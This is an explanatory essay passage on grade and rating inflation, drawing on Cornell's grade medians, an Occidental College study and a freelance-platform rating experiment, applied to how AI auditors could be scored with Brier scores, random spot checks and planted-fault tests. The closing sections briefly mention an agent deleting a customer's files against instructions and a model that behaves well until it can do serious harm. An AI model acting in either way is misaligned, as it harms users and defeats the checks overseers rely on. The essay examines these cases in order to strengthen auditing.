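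Cornell made this worse by putting the medians online in 1998 but not adding them to transcripts until 2008. For ten years, students could use them to find courses with high grades, but employers couldn't use them to discount those grades. *University Says Goodbye to Grade Medians* (Senzon, 2024) reports that Cornell took the medians off the website in 2011, but students went on sharing them on Reddit. In December 2023, the Faculty Senate voted to remove them from new transcripts too. The university was no longer advertising easy courses, but employers also lost the context they had gained in 2008.

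Showing averages to the raters can backfire too. *Information and Inflation* studied Occidental College, which began sending its teachers the average grades across campus. Grades then rose by 0.08 points more in courses that had been stricter than average than in lenient ones. Grading became more consistent, but mostly because strict teachers raised their grades.

### Should AI auditors publish their pass rates?

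Suppose one AI auditor passes 95% of the systems it examines and another passes 60%. Customers would like to know this, but if developers choose their own auditors, they could use a public table of pass rates to find an easy pass. The stricter auditor would lose clients, or might loosen its standard as the teachers at Occidental did.

Cornell's experience may overstate the danger. The few leading developers probably already know which auditors are lenient, while most customers don't, so publishing the figures would mainly inform customers. Customers would see the figures at the same time as developers and could put less trust in certificates from an auditor that passes nearly everyone, which would make those certificates less valuable to developers.

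This works only if the certificate's value depends on customers' trust. Under a law like Connecticut's, a developer may want the certificate for its effect in court, and a judge might give it the same weight no matter which auditor issued it.

Pass rates are also hard to interpret. A strict auditor might pass 95% of systems because careful developers prefer that auditor. Assigning auditors at random would make the rates comparable and stop developers from using them to shop for a lenient auditor. Where developers choose their auditor, it would be safer to publish how many of each auditor's passes were overturned by back-checks, since developers have less reason to want an auditor whose passes are often overturned.

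### "Best Freelancer I've Hired"

On the online labour market where nearly everyone gets five stars, changing the wording of the form had a large effect. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analyses a 90-day experiment in which the platform added one private question to the form employers fill in after a job, and randomly assigned employers to different versions of the question.

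| Version | Possible answers, from worst to best | Average, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Comparison with others | Worst Freelancer I've Hired, Below Average, Average, Above Average, Well Above Average, Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| Comparison with expectations | Six answers, from "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

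The top mark made up 80.6% of answers when the scale used numbers, but no more than 35.8% in any version that used words. The first two versions asked the same question, so the difference between them must come from the answer options.

The ratings also became more informative. Freelancers who got a five, the top number, were 1.18 times as likely as average to be rehired by the same employer, while those rated "Best Freelancer I've Hired" were 1.56 times as likely. The numbers had been little more than a pass or fail, because employers almost never rehired anyone they had given less than a five.

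Garg and Johari attribute this to people's dislike of feeling dishonest. Calling a mediocre freelancer the best you have ever hired feels like a lie, while giving them five out of five doesn't when everyone does it. Employers using the comparison version still rated over 80% of freelancers "Above Average" or better, but that version had three grades above average, which left room to distinguish between them.

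It is less clear whether the effect would last. Average ratings didn't rise during the 90 days, whereas they had risen by 0.3 stars in the first three months after the platform launched a numeric scale in 2007. But among employers who rated at least ten jobs, scores rose at a rate that would add about a point after 100 ratings. The new ratings were also private, and private scores on the same platform had started to rise in 2015 once they affected freelancers' profiles. The same could happen to the worded ratings.

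An AI auditor will rate far more than 100 systems, its ratings will be public, and the client may be paying, so guilt will do less to prevent inflated ratings than it did in the experiment. Specific wording could still help because it is easier to check. A second team can test a claim like "we had full access for three months and found no way to make the system reveal patient records", whereas "excellent" is hard to disprove.

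### Scoring the raters

A rater whose grades are compared with what happens later has a reason to be accurate, whatever the scale looks like. The simplest method asks the rater for a probability instead of a grade. For each case, the score is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. The average over all cases is called the Brier score, and lower is better. It penalises a rater for being too harsh as well as too lenient.

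Suppose 200 customer-service chatbots each have a 10% chance of leaking private data within a year (the numbers are invented). A careful auditor forecasts 10% for each, and a lenient one forecasts 2%. If 20 chatbots leak data, the careful auditor gets a Brier score of 0.090 and the lenient one gets 0.096, where lower is better. The gap is small, but the lenient auditor would score better only if fewer than 12 chatbots leaked, which would happen about 2% of the time if the leaks were independent.

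The forecast has to apply to the system that customers use. If an auditor finds a fault and the developer fixes it, the system may run safely all year, and the auditor's original warning will look like a mistake. Auditors should therefore make the scored forecast after the repairs, so that they don't get worse scores for finding faults that developers then fix.

The same arithmetic favours the lenient auditor when disasters are rare. Suppose ten advanced systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The careful auditor reports that figure, and the lenient one reports one in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens in ten years, which would leave the lenient auditor with the better record. The careful auditor would do better on average over many centuries, but nobody will choose auditors using records that long.

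### What could stand in for a disaster?

Flaws found after certification are much more common than disasters. Energy labels offer a model, because manufacturers mostly declare their own energy class and national authorities check some products afterwards. According to the European Commission, laboratories in one EU-funded exercise tested 265 products and found that 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted margin of error.

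We can't use that figure to estimate how accurate the labels are overall, because the authorities chose products they already suspected. Testing is also expensive, at €1,000 to €10,000 for a typical model. From 2017 to the end of 2025, the authorities recorded 3,147 in-depth inspections, while the EU's product registry holds about two million models.

For AI, it would be better to draw certified products at random and give outside testers the same amount of time on each. If testers spent 100 hours on each chatbot and found serious flaws in five of 50 certified by one auditor, but in 15 of 50 similar chatbots certified by another, the second auditor would need to explain the difference. Counting the flaws people report would be less fair, because more people look for flaws in popular chatbots.

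Counts of real incidents have a similar weakness, because developers often control whether anyone hears about them. If auditors won more work when their clients had fewer reported incidents, they would have a reason to prefer secretive clients. Mandatory reporting would help, as long as someone checked that developers complied.

These substitutes are useful only to the extent that they are related to the disasters they stand in for. Counting the cases where an agent deletes a customer's files against instructions is informative, because such an agent might do something much worse with more power. But counts of small failures would miss a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

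With only a handful of advanced systems, there may also be too few certified products to compare auditors. One solution is to give every auditor a model with deliberately planted faults. The right answers are then known at once, and an auditor who finds three faults out of ten can't blame bad luck as easily as one whose client has an accident. But auditors will probably try harder if they recognise the exercise, and planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.
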